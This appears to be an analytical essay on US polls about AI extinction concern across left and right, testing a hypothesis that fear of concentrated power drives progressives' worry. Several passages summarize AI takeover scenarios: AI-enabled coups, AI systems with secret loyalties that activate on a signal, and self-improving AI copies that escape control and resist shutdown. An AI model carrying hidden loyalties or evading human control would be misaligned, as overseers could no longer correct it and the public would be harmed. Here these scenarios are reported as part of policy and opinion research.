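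In a YouGov poll four months later, 1,128 adult citizens chose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. This time, more Republicans than Democrats chose "Robots / artificial intelligence" (18% to 12%), but the margin of error for this difference is about ±7 points. Climate change again complicates the comparison, because 56% of Democrats used one of their three choices on it, compared with 12% of Republicans. Republicans were more likely to choose a religious apocalypse (19% to 5%).

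In February and March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens a question without this competition between threats. 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. The 9-point gap is probably real, but the question didn't mention AI, so some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons or engineered viruses.

The September 2026 poll returned to AI and compared respondents by ideology instead of party. The table collects these results. A minus sign means more concern on the right.

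| Date | Answer counted | Groups compared | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI is the single most likely cause of extinction | Democrats, Republicans | 3% | 6% | −3 |
| May 2023 | AI is a threat to humanity | Biden voters, Trump voters | 60% | 70% | −10 |
| Summer 2023 | AI could someday threaten the human race | Democrats, Republicans | 75% | 78% | −3 |
| 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | Liberals, conservatives | 42% | 45% | −3 |
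| April 2025 | AI will threaten humanity's future | Democrats, Republicans | 60% | 53% | +7 |
| August 2025 | AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | Democrats, Republicans | 12% | 18% | −6 |
| Feb.–March 2026 | Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | Democrats, Republicans | 46% | 37% | +9 |
| September 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | Liberals, conservatives | 61% | 44% | +17 |

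The claim that conservatives worry less was false or unsupported in 2023, doubtful in 2025 and well supported by September 2026. The last result is the strongest because YouGov compares it with an equivalent result from 2023. Even if each poll had only 300 liberals and 300 conservatives, the 17-point gap and the 20-point swing since 2023 would exceed their margins of error, which would be about ±10 and ±15 points. One pair of polls is still weak evidence of the gap's size, which could be closer to 10 points than to 17.

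The type of question matters too. Since 2025, Democrats or liberals have been more worried than Republicans or conservatives whenever pollsters asked directly about concern or about a threat to humanity. The one exception asked people to choose among causes, so Democrats' worry about the climate obscures how worried they are about AI. No poll with a published party breakdown shows whether conservatives think extinction from AI is less *likely*, as opposed to less concerning.

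The effect of measuring ideology instead of party is harder to determine. Comparing liberals with conservatives leaves out moderates, who made up nearly half of adults in AP-NORC's April poll. This would normally widen a gap, but in Texas the gap in economic worry was slightly smaller by ideology than by party. The 17-point gap in September is nearly twice the 9-point party gap from the winter. This could be because the September poll used ideology, because it named AI or because opinion had changed over six months. A party breakdown of the September question would help to separate these explanations, but YouGov's summary gives figures only for liberals and conservatives.

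Age does not easily explain the change. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and older. Conservatives are older on average, so if only age mattered, they would have been less worried than liberals. They were not, which suggests that in 2023 conservatives may even have been somewhat more worried than liberals of the same age.

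Conservatives were about as worried about extinction in 2026 as in 2023. Their concern may have dipped in between, because the national figure did. If conservatives are about a third of adults and stayed at 45% throughout, everyone else would have had to average about 32% in late 2024. More plausibly, concern fell on both sides, then returned to its old level among conservatives and rose well above it among liberals.

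### Compared with the gap in general concern

The gap in extinction concern has mostly changed along with the gap in general concern. The questions used to measure general concern varied over time, so small differences between the columns in the table below mean little.

| Period | Gap in extinction concern | Gap in general concern |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | −3 to −10 | about −13 (more concerned than excited) |
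| March–June 2025 | +7 | +2 (negative effects on society); +1 (more concerned than excited) |
| August 2025 | −6 | −9 (negative feelings about AI) |
| Feb.–March 2026 | +9 | +7 (negative impact on the US) |
| September 2026 | +17 (by ideology) | +24 (risks are "very serious") |

The 2023 figure for general concern comes from the Pew Research Center. In March 2025, YouGov found that 41% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans expected AI to have negative effects on society. In June 2025, Anderson and Bishop found Democrats and Republicans equally concerned. The 2026 figures come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center and YouGov.

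The two results from August 2025 come from the same YouGov respondents. Republicans in that sample were more likely than Democrats to name AI as a cause of extinction, and more of them had negative feelings about AI in general (43% versus 34%). Both differences are within the margin of error, so YouGov may have happened to draw an unusually wary group of Republicans that month.

The two surveys closest in time are from early 2026, when Annenberg and YouGov interviewed people during some of the same weeks. Annenberg found a 7-point gap between left and right on AI's overall impact, and YouGov found a 9-point gap on extinction from technology. Given the margins of error, these gaps are practically the same. There is no good evidence that left and right disagree more about extinction than about AI in general.

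Democrats and Republicans differ much more over some other harms than over the end of the human race, where the gap was 9 points. In the same YouGov poll, 75% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans were concerned about technology's effect on the environment, a gap of 36 points. The gap on economic inequality was 26 points (70% and 44%). Republicans were more concerned than Democrats about the effect on moral values, by 75% to 63%.

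One reason the two gaps move together could be that people answer extinction questions partly from their overall feeling about AI. Few respondents have studied how an AI system might kill everyone, but most have some idea of whether they like the technology. In the Rethink Priorities survey, the people who worried most about AI in daily life were mainly those who expected it to do more harm than good, and this expectation was more strongly associated with worry than a belief in extinction was. This correlation fits the idea that extinction concern grows out of a general attitude, but it could also mean that everyday harms are easier to worry about.

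People's overall feelings about AI don't always follow political lines. The research group Clearer Thinking, for example, found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI. If people's general attitude toward AI drives their answers about extinction, liberals and conservatives should differ on extinction mainly when they differ on AI as a whole, which is roughly the pattern in the polls.

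The two reversals came about differently, however. In Pew's surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by about 10 points among Democrats between 2023 and 2026 and fell by about 10 among Republicans. Extinction concern rose by 19 points among liberals and fell by only 1 among conservatives. Conservatives becoming more relaxed about AI could therefore explain about half of the reversal in general concern but almost none of the reversal in extinction concern. For extinction, the main question is why liberals became so much more worried.

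### Three recent polls without party figures

Other polls from 2026 show how common concern about extinction is, but their published summaries don't compare left and right. The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, and 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). The breakdown by party is available only to paying subscribers.

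This is well below the 44% who chose "likely" in YouGov's poll three years earlier, although other measures suggest that worry has grown since then. One poll surveyed registered voters and the other surveyed adult citizens. YouGov also asked about AI as part of a long list of possible catastrophes, which may have made people more pessimistic. The share of people who answer "likely" can vary widely between polls even when the question sets no time limit.

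Only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not name it, and about 2% did both. So roughly 1 in 13 of the people who considered extinction likely named AI as a top issue, compared with about 1 in 18 of everyone else. This belief seems to have made people only slightly more likely to treat AI as a political priority. A large gap between liberals and conservatives in extinction concern might therefore have little effect on how they vote.

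By September, there were warnings in the news about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) acting outside human control. In the middle of the month, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Concern was even higher two weeks later in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

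The total of 73% is 30 points higher than YouGov's national figure from June 2025. Some of the increase may be real, since liberals' concern had clearly risen by then. But "could potentially threaten human survival" is a much weaker claim than "will cause the end of the human race", and the 2023 polls show that such a difference in wording alone can change the result by 30 points.

Quinnipiac also asked which danger concerned people more, and about 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. So some people who fear for human survival may be thinking of a dictator or terrorist with powerful AI, not a system that has escaped human control. Polls with only a general question about whether AI could end humanity don't separate these two fears.

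Someone who distrusts the people who own and control AI has an obvious reason to fear misuse, but not necessarily a reason to think that AI will turn against its owners. Distrust of powerful people is therefore a natural explanation for liberals' extra concern if that concern is mostly about misuse. If it is mostly about autonomous AI, the explanation also has to show why distrust of people would lead to fear of AI itself. Quinnipiac's summary gives answers only for all adults, not by party, so it can't show which fear is behind the gap between left and right.

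## What is the acceleration hypothesis?

The acceleration hypothesis is one attempt to explain how distrust of powerful people could turn into fear of AI itself. It has three steps:

1. People on the left are more troubled than conservatives by concentrated private wealth and power.
2. They see AI as speeding up that concentration.
3. This makes them readier to believe that AI could do severe harm, including destroying humanity.

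Nobody seems to have published the argument under this name or with all three steps, so it is an informal conjecture rather than an established theory. Several writers have come close. Talking Points Memo's *AI, ‘Populism’ and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La* asks how much hostility to AI comes from "anti-oligarchic sentiment", meaning resentment that a tiny group of billionaires makes the big decisions about a technology that will change everyone's life. But the hostility that prompted the essay crossed party lines, so it explains why Americans in general dislike AI, not why the left worries more. The essay also warns that an explanation can be logical and still have little to do with how the public forms its opinions.

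In *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), the writer Jasmine Sun defines "AI populism" as a worldview that treats AI as "an elite political project to be resisted". People who hold it think the purpose of AI is to lay off workers and watch the population, so they don't much care whether chatbots are useful or driverless taxis are safe. Sun doesn't limit this worldview to the left. *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, a response to her essay, questions whether most people have formed any new worldview about AI and attributes the backlash to resentment of elites.

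Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, has come closer to joining the two fears. In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, an April 2026 op-ed for the Wall Street Journal, he accused Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and other billionaires of investing in AI to increase their own wealth and power. He also cited warnings from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio that AI could wipe out humanity or turn against it. But he listed these dangers separately, along with loneliness, deepfakes and electric bills, and did not say that one fear leads to the other. He connected these dangers by saying that the AI industry had spent more than $185 million to stop the government from acting on any of them.

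The acceleration hypothesis is a guess about why some people are worried, so it differs from accelerationism, which is a view about what should happen. A popular online version of accelerationism, "effective accelerationism" or e/acc, spread in 2023 in reaction to people who wanted to slow AI down. *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (Lovely, 2024) traces it to the reactionary writer Nick Land, who wanted to intensify capitalism until it produced a posthuman future powered by AI. Someone on the left who thinks AI is speeding up the concentration of power would normally oppose accelerationism. An accelerationist could agree that the hypothesis describes the left correctly and still think the left's fears are mistaken.

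### How AI could concentrate power

Many on the left believe that AI concentrates power. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) describes populist politicians, mostly on the left, who expect AI to make an unequal economy more unequal. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* calls AI "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech".

Machines have had this effect before. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick retells the political theorist Langdon Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers in California developed in the 1950s. It was very productive, but only well-funded growers could afford one, and the others could not compete. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and around 32,000 jobs were lost.

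AI could concentrate political power as well as wealth. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes in detail how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country. The report starts from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants. A ruler will probably fall if enough of them refuse to obey. If AI could do their work, this check on rulers would disappear.

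Forethought identifies three risk factors for an AI-enabled coup. First, leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them personally, whereas human officials might have put the law first. Second, someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems. A military system, for example, might obey the government for years until the person who had tampered with it gave a signal. Third, a few people could have exclusive access to AI that surpasses top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects would be best placed to stage a coup, and Forethought thinks one could happen even in an established democracy.

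*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds an economic route, in which AI makes the economy grow explosively and a head start becomes a permanent advantage. With the same head start, the leader's share of output rises if growth itself speeds up. In an invented example, two countries follow the same growth path, but one is a year ahead. If output doubles every year, the leader is always twice as rich as the follower and has 67% of their combined output. If output instead doubles in the first year, triples in the second and quadruples in the third, the leader becomes two, three and then four times as rich as the follower, and its share rises from 67% to 75% to 80%, although it is still only one year ahead. A country or company in this position could make its lead permanent by filing patents on a huge scale or by shaping regulations in its own favor.

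These arguments are about systems that don't fully exist yet, and few voters can have read them. But the hypothesis only requires people on the left to have a rough sense that AI is making Elon Musk and a few others richer and harder to control.

### Why fear of billionaires might not become fear of extinction

The step from concentrated power to extinction is the weakest part of the hypothesis. The Forethought scenario works only if AI obeys the people who control it, since a dictator can replace soldiers only with machines that follow orders. A person can therefore fear billionaires with obedient AI and still think that rogue AI, meaning AI that escapes human control, is a fantasy. Some left-wing writers take this position, as the title of Truthout's *AI Won't Overthrow Us, But It Will Optimize the Capitalist Death Machine* shows.

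Concentrated power doesn't automatically lead to catastrophe, either. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), anyone who thinks it does has to explain how the powerful would come to do harm and why courts, elections and other ways of correcting them would fail. Even a permanent tyranny would normally leave most people alive, since tyrants have little reason to kill everyone.

Sanders's proposals show that the two fears call for different remedies. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he proposed a national fund that would hold a direct stake in the largest developers. The fund would spread the wealth, but a system that escaped control would be just as deadly if the public owned half of it. In September 2026, he also announced a bill to ban superintelligence (AI smarter than any human), according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent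 AI* (2026). A ban could prevent extinction, but the billionaires would keep their fortunes and all the AI they already have.

There are two plausible links between the fears. One is that companies racing for profit neglect safety. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, describe how competition could push companies to cut corners and hand more and more decisions to AI systems, until society depends on them. But they list this race and rogue AI as separate sources of risk. Someone who believes that greed makes companies careless may expect only faulty products and mass layoffs. To fear extinction, that person would also have to believe that careless companies could build an AI system nobody can stop.

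This link also fits awkwardly with a fear of concentrated power. The pressure to cut corners comes from competition between several companies. If one company were far ahead, it could slow down and test its systems, but it would also have the most power. A person who worries about both has to believe either that a few companies can dominate society while still competing fiercely, or that competition comes first and monopoly later. Neither belief is unreasonable, but the link depends on holding one of them, so it is less direct than it first appears.

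The other link is psychological. People who distrust a company come to distrust what it makes. They may have no theory of how AI could kill everyone, but they don't believe the company when it promises that its product is safe. This could help explain why the gap is so recent, because Democrats soured on AI companies after 2024 (The Washington Times, 2026), and liberals' concern about extinction rose at roughly the same time.

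But distrust can also lower concern about extinction. Some of the best-known warnings come from the heads of AI companies, and people who think these executives are liars may dismiss the warnings as advertising for a supposedly all-powerful product. The effect of distrust probably depends on whether people hear about the danger mainly from the companies or from their critics.

A third connection comes from an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, where one commenter argued that a person who used AI to seize power would make it much easier for AI to seize power for itself. The plotter would have to trust the AI with weapons and institutions, and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. If so, people who fear power-hungry billionaires also have good reason to fear rogue AI. But probably few poll respondents have reasoned this way.

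### A socialist case for fearing extinction

The fullest left-wing argument connecting capitalism to extinction is an essay by the journalist Lovely, which the socialist magazine Jacobin ran as a cover story in January 2024. Lovely explains in *My Cover Story in Jacobin* that he based it on interviews and correspondence with about three dozen people, including leading AI researchers.

Hendrycks's argument begins with the race for profit. Google was alarmed by competition from OpenAI, so it declared a "code red" and rushed to release its own chatbot, Bard. Employees objected and called Bard "a pathological liar" in internal discussions, but Google released it anyway. Hendrycks told an interviewer that cutting corners on safety largely drives AI development, and that under such pressure the developers' intentions may not matter much.

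Lovely also thinks that investors can overpower arrangements meant to protect the public. OpenAI's nonprofit board had a duty to humanity, not to shareholders. In November 2023 it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within a week, Altman had returned with the help of Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and most of the directors who had fired him had left. This is a good example of the power of money, but it is weaker evidence that profit defeats safety, because Lovely himself reports that the directors acted mainly out of distrust of Altman, not because of an immediate danger from AI.

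Lovely writes that the companies hope to sell an obedient AI that could do any job. It would be the perfect employee, since it would never tire or need a break. He expects the business to be winner-takes-all and to concentrate wealth and power even more than software has. He quotes Altman's 2021 prediction that "even more power will shift from labor to capital".

Lovely argues that the abilities that make this product so profitable also make it deadly. If a system could do most of a person's work for a few dollars a day, its owners would want to run enormous numbers of copies. Some of the copies could do AI research and design better systems, which could design better ones still, until they were capable enough to take control from humanity. They could do this without hating people, if people were an obstacle to whatever goals they had. Lovely suggests that switching them off might be harder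 than unplugging the New York Stock Exchange, because by then AI would probably be the most valuable thing in existence.

This is a stronger link than carelessness alone, because the desire for profit both leads people to build the dangerous systems and makes the owners unwilling to stop them. Lovely concludes that the struggle over AI is "capitalism versus humanity".

The main weakness in Lovely's account is that the danger may not depend on capitalism. Governments also race each other. The Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons without shareholders, and Hendrycks and colleagues include Chernobyl among their examples of disasters caused by organizational failure. A socialist government could build dangerous AI because it feared a foreign rival. Lovely convincingly describes the present, when companies build the most advanced systems, but doesn't show that a different economic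 system would be safe.

The essay also contains some evidence against the acceleration hypothesis. In early 2024, Lovely complained that the left had been "conspicuously quiet" about extinction. When socialists wrote about AI, they usually discussed discrimination or the effects of automation on workers with weak unions. Many of the people most worried about concentrated power, then, had not become worried about extinction. In 2023 polls, liberals were likewise no more concerned about extinction than conservatives. Either most people on the left don't naturally connect concentrated power with extinction, or something after 2023 made the connection easier to see.

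### Measuring the indirect effect

Researchers could test the hypothesis with mediation analysis, the method that Castelo and Ward used to study why conservatives were less comfortable with driverless cars. It divides the total link between ideology and extinction concern into two parts:

$$c = c' + a \cdot b$$

All four numbers are in standard deviations. The total effect, *c*, is the change in extinction concern when conservatism rises by one standard deviation, and *a* is the change in worry about concentrated power for the same rise. *b* is the change in extinction concern when worry about power rises by one standard deviation among people who are equally conservative. Multiplying *a* by *b* gives the indirect effect, the part of the total effect that runs through worry about power. The rest is the direct effect, *c′*, the effect of ideology among people who are equally worried about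 power.

The formula comes from two regressions:

$$\text{power worry} = a \times \text{conservatism} + \text{error}$$

$$\text{extinction concern} = c' \times \text{conservatism} + b \times \text{power worry} + \text{error}$$

Replacing "power worry" in the second equation with the right-hand side of the first turns the effect of conservatism into *c′* + *a·b*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *a* = −0.5, *b* = 0.4 and *c* = −0.25. A person who is one standard deviation more conservative would worry half a standard deviation less about power, which would lower their extinction concern by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The indirect effect is therefore −0.2, so worry about power would account for 80% of the total ideological difference. The remaining −0.05 would have some other cause.

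If *a* is zero, the hypothesis fails whatever *b* is. Even if *b* were 0.9, so that worry about power and extinction concern almost always went together, worry about power would raise extinction concern equally among conservatives and progressives, so it could not create a gap. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes some conservatives who also fear concentrated power, so *a* could plausibly be zero.

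Under the formula, the hypothesis could also have been true in 2023, when there was little or no gap. If *a·b* was −0.2 and *c* was zero, *c′* must have been +0.2. Conservatives would have had some other source of extinction concern, perhaps religion, that exactly offset their lower worry about power. That is possible, but it would be quite a coincidence. A defender of the hypothesis could use the same argument to explain away almost any result for the overall gap, so a proper test has to measure *a* and *b* themselves.

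A large indirect effect would still not prove that worry about power causes extinction concern. *What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports on the Clearer Thinking study, in which 403 people rated 16 concerns about AI, including concentration of power and superintelligence as separate items. All the concerns were positively correlated with each other, with an average correlation of 0.48. Some people are apparently more worried about everything to do with AI, so researchers could find a fairly large *b* even if worry about power had no effect of its own. They could reduce this problem by comparing people who are equally worried about something unrelated, such as low-quality AI content.

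Cause and effect could also run the other way, since someone convinced that AI could kill everyone has good reason to start worrying about who controls it. Sun points out that people may also use AI to justify policies they already wanted. A person who has long supported a tax on billionaires might accept warnings about extinction partly because they are another argument against billionaires.

### Four predictions

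The hypothesis leads to at least four predictions that data could refute.

1. Progressives should be more worried than conservatives that AI will concentrate power, and this difference should be larger than the difference in extinction concern. In standard deviations, *b* is almost always below 1, so only part of any difference in worry about power carries over to extinction. If the difference over power turned out to be smaller, it could not explain the whole gap in extinction concern.

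2. Ideology should matter little among people who are equally worried about power. A conservative who fears Big Tech as much as a typical progressive does should be about as concerned about extinction. If progressives are still much more concerned in this comparison, most of the gap has another cause.

3. Worry about power should have risen before extinction concern or together with it. If liberals' worry about AI and concentrated power stayed level while their extinction concern was rising between 2023 and 2026, or rose only afterwards, it is unlikely to have caused the increase.

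4. Changing who controls AI should change how dangerous progressives think it is. Researchers could describe the same powerful system to everyone in a survey, but tell a random half that a billionaire's company owns it and the other half that a public body does. Progressives should be less concerned about extinction when the owner is public, and the difference should be smaller among conservatives. If ownership makes no difference to progressives, the hypothesis is probably false.

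The experiment would be the most informative test because the first three predictions might come true even if neither worry affected the other. Dislike of a president who is friendly with AI companies could make Democrats more worried about both concentrated power and extinction. That dislike could not so easily explain why people think the same machine is less likely to end humanity when it has a different owner.

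## Does worry about concentrated power explain progressives' concern?

Nobody has shown that worry about concentrated power explains progressives' concern about AI risk. Good evidence supports step 1 of the acceleration hypothesis, that people on the left are more troubled by concentrated wealth and power. Step 2, that they see AI as speeding up this concentration, seems true of wealth but is doubtful for power. Step 3, that this worry makes people more afraid for humanity's survival, has hardly any direct evidence.

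### Who objects to concentrated wealth and power?

In a December 2025 survey from Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), 6,265 people chose between two descriptions of the country: things are "rigged for the elite" and only big corporations and the wealthy can get ahead, or things are mostly fair and anyone who works hard and plays by the rules can get ahead. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 88% thought the country was rigged, compared with 41% of Trump voters. This 47-point gap is much larger than any of the partisan gaps over AI.

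Part of it probably reflects who was president. In the same survey, 83% of Harris voters and 40% of Trump voters said their lives had become less affordable over the past year, although prices had presumably risen about as much for both groups. People seem to judge the economy more harshly when the other party is in power, and they may judge its fairness the same way.

The pollster's motives are another reason for caution. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, calls the Blue Rose report a Democratic messaging document. The criticism is reasonable, since the report ends by comparing how much different video topics increase support for Democrats. The poll's wording may have widened the gap if some Trump voters recognized it as Democratic language, but it is unlikely to account for most of the 47 points.

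Left and right seem closer on technology companies in particular. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of about 1,200 adults in which 71% thought tech companies had too much power and 2% thought they had too little. Axios reports that the findings held across political lines.

The ideological difference reappears when people have to compare companies with the government. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that in 2019, 58% of voters were more concerned about the government and 35% about tech companies. Opinion has since swung by 28 points, so slightly more voters are now concerned about Big Tech. Republicans and independents are split, so most of Big Tech's lead presumably comes from Democrats. Very conservative voters still consider big government the greater threat, by 11 points.

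Conservatives also worry about concentrated power, but many think first of the state. Asking about "concentration of power" is therefore a poor way to separate left from right unless the pollster specifies whose power.

### Do progressives expect AI to make it worse?

If people simply applied their general view of the economy to AI, a question about AI profits should divide them almost as much as a question about a rigged system. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research asked 6,594 people whether tech companies should be able to make as much money from AI as the market allows, or should have their profits limited and be held financially responsible for the jobs AI eliminates. 64% of Harris voters and 46% of Trump voters preferred the second option, a gap of 18 points.

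In the same survey, 50% of Trump voters and 47% of Harris voters wanted to fund a program for displaced workers with a tax on the companies that profit most from AI. The figures are close partly because the other option, a tax on people with more than $50 million, drew more Harris voters (33%) than Trump voters (20%). Still, the support among Trump voters doesn't suggest that they are relaxed about who gets the money from AI.

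These questions are about policy, so they test step 2 only indirectly. A person could expect AI to make billionaires richer and still oppose a limit on profits. The YouGov poll from February and March 2026 is a better test. It found a 26-point partisan gap in concern about technology's effect on economic inequality. In the full results, *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), more people were concerned about corporate power (70%) than about inequality (57%). YouGov's summary mentions a partisan gap on inequality but none on corporate power, which may mean the gap there was smaller.

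Many Americans expect AI's benefits to go to people at the top. *AI at Work* (2026) reports that 51% of workers surveyed by the liberal group Groundwork Collaborative and the polling company Ipsos thought widespread use of AI at work would only or mostly benefit owners and executives. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Ramamurti concludes from a Blue Rose survey of 12,000 people that Americans want the gains shared broadly and equally. Neither result shows how much left and right differ on these views, and the more widely both sides share a view, the less it can explain a gap in their concern about AI.

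The Clearer Thinking study tests step 2 in more detail. In October 2025, the researchers recruited 403 people in the United States through Positly, an online platform for finding study participants. They presented 16 possible concerns about AI, one at a time and in random order, and participants rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). From most to least worrying on average, the concerns were:

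1. misinformation
2. scams and manipulation
3. authoritarian control
4. job losses
5. concentration of power
6. autonomous weapons
7. giving more and more control to AI
8. ideological bias
9. plagiarism
10. discrimination
11. inequality
12. people secretly using AI
13. superintelligence
14. low-quality content
15. relationships with AI
16. the suffering of AI systems themselves

Many concerns ranked next to each other had such similar averages that their order could be due to chance. Superintelligence ranked low, but even its average was above 2 ("somewhat concerned").

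The researchers measured how conservative or progressive participants were in general, on fiscal issues and on social issues. They put all three measures into a regression with nine other traits, including age, gender, education, income and religiosity, to predict each person's average rating across the 16 concerns. None of the ideology measures had a statistically significant effect. Women were slightly more concerned than men (β = 0.25), and more spiritual people were slightly more concerned (β = 0.12). Together, the 12 traits explained only 8% of the variation in these ratings.

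This regression could have missed a small effect of ideology. The three measures overlap heavily, since most people who call themselves conservative are also fiscally or socially conservative, and a regression can't easily separate the effects of such similar measures. But even if ideology accounted for all of the 8%, its correlation with average concern would be only about √0.08, or 0.28.

It isn't surprising that ideology made no clear difference in October 2025, because Pew Research Center had found Democrats and Republicans equally concerned about AI four months earlier. The same study might have given a different result a year later.

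Ideology was correlated with two of the 16 concerns. More conservative participants worried less about inequality (r = −0.22, 95% CI −0.32 to −0.13) and discrimination (r = −0.16). Fiscal and social conservatism had almost identical correlations with worry about inequality (−0.22 and −0.21), so there is no sign that free-market views matter more than traditional moral ones.

Concentration of power was not one of the two. Travis M. writes in *What's scaring people about AI?* that when no correlation appears under a concern, the researchers found none. But according to the longer technical report, Travis M. listed a correlation only if it was statistically significant and larger than 0.15 in either direction. A correlation of −0.14 between conservatism and worry about concentrated power would therefore be missing from the report, although it would be nearly as strong as the one for discrimination.

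A weak correlation between ideology and concern about concentrated power is still a problem for the hypothesis, which requires progressives and conservatives to differ enough about power to produce a noticeable difference in their concern about extinction. The definitions participants read may explain why ideology mattered more for inequality than for power. Inequality was defined as gains from AI going mostly to "wealthy or influential parties", while the definition of concentrated power mentioned individuals, corporations and governments. A conservative who feared an all-powerful federal government and a progressive who feared Elon Musk could both have chosen "extremely concerned" about concentrated power.

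A random half of the study's participants also read a longer description of each concern, and the one for concentrated power was entirely about AI companies. In it, readers imagine a company with a billion workers, many as brilliant as Einstein. If the word "governments" had hidden a difference between left and right, that difference should be larger among people who read this description. The published reports don't give separate correlations for the two halves.

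### Does worry about power turn into fear of extinction?

The Clearer Thinking study is less helpful on step 3. Progressives were more worried than conservatives about AI and inequality but not noticeably more worried about superintelligence, so there was little difference in that second worry for concern about power to explain. Spirituality was the only measured trait listed as correlating with worry about superintelligence (r = 0.20).

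This seems to be only weak evidence against step 3. If worry about inequality raised worry about superintelligence by as much as the average correlation between concerns (0.48), the effect of conservatism through inequality would be −0.22 × 0.48, or about −0.11. That is too small to appear in the report, so we would expect about the same result whether or not step 3 is true.

Worry about superintelligence also differs from worry about extinction. The short definition described AI that far surpasses humans and shapes civilization, "potentially in ways harmful to humanity". The longer description first said that one person could use such an AI to control the world, then explained how it might escape control and end all life. Someone afraid of a billionaire dictator and someone afraid of rogue AI would both have given a high rating. This matters because about half of Americans told Quinnipiac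 they worried more about people misusing AI than about autonomous AI.

Differences between age groups don't fit step 3 very well. In a May 2026 poll for *The Economist*, YouGov (2026) found that young adults were more likely than older people to believe AI will create economic gains that benefit everyone. Yet in YouGov's 2023 poll, adults under 30 were twice as likely as those 65 and older to be concerned about AI ending humanity. If resentment about who benefits were a major source of extinction concern, we wouldn't expect the age group most worried about extinction to be the most hopeful that everyone will benefit. But the polls are three years apart, and young people may differ from older people in many other ways that affect extinction concern.

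People can also care about both dangers without one fear causing the other. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) asked 330 Americans, recruited through the research platform Prolific, to compare goals for AI. Of the participants, 30% were Democrats, 30% Republicans and 40% independents. They first wrote down their own hopes and fears, then looked through the views of 100 influential people in AI whom *Time* magazine had selected and interviewed.

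For the vote, participants imagined the world ten years from now and answered the question "What do you wish we spent the money on?" Each chose one goal from each of ten random pairs. The 40 goals were based on 20 hopes and 20 fears of the influential people. To catch inattentive voters, the researchers added a pair in which one goal was to stop AI from turning everyone into pineapples overnight.

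Moreira and colleagues ranked the goals by how often they won. "Prevent AI from destroying humanity" came 6th and "Prevent centralizing power from AI in few hands" came 9th. Making sure that AI upholds human rights came first, and preventing strict regulations from slowing AI down came last.

The difference between 6th and 9th place means little. The 330 participants cast ten votes each, so each goal appeared about 165 times and its winning percentage has a margin of error of about ±8 points. There are 780 possible pairs of goals, so only about four participants would have chosen directly between preventing extinction and preventing centralized power.

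The fears that participants wrote down before seeing anyone else's are more revealing. Fewer jobs was by far the most common theme, with 144 mentions, while AI becoming uncontrollable had 49. The researchers listed 12 themes that at least ten people had raised, and concentrated power was not among them. Some answers about it may have been counted under "irresponsible use of AI" (66 mentions), which included exploitation by corporations and governments. Even so, loss of control seems to have come to mind more readily than a few people gaining too much power. The opposite would be expected if most people came to fear extinction because they feared billionaires, although the hypothesis is only about people on the left.

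The published results don't show how Democrats and Republicans ranked the two goals. Moreira and colleagues write that Republicans were more negative than Democrats about AI overall, which would fit other surveys from before 2025. But they also write in one place that men were less hopeful than women and in another that they were more hopeful, so the direction of the party difference is uncertain too.

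The researchers have released their anonymized data, so someone else could calculate the rankings by party. But because the pairs were random, only about 50 of the 330 participants would have voted on both extinction and centralized power at some point. That would leave about 15 in each major party, too few to tell whether Democrats who prioritize one also tend to prioritize the other.

### An experiment with three political speeches

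All these results are correlations. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to testing cause and effect. In October and early November 2024, the researchers surveyed 11,418 people, 3,979 of them in the United States and the rest in Germany and Italy. They preregistered the study by publishing their plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out an interesting result afterwards and present it as the original question.

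The researchers randomly assigned most participants to read one of three short speeches by a fictitious politician. In the optimistic speech, AI and automation would create jobs and increase opportunities for everyone. In the pessimistic speech, jobs would disappear, wages would fall, and the benefits would be "increasingly concentrated in the hands of tech tycoons". The balanced speech combined both possibilities. A control group of 3,304 people read no speech.

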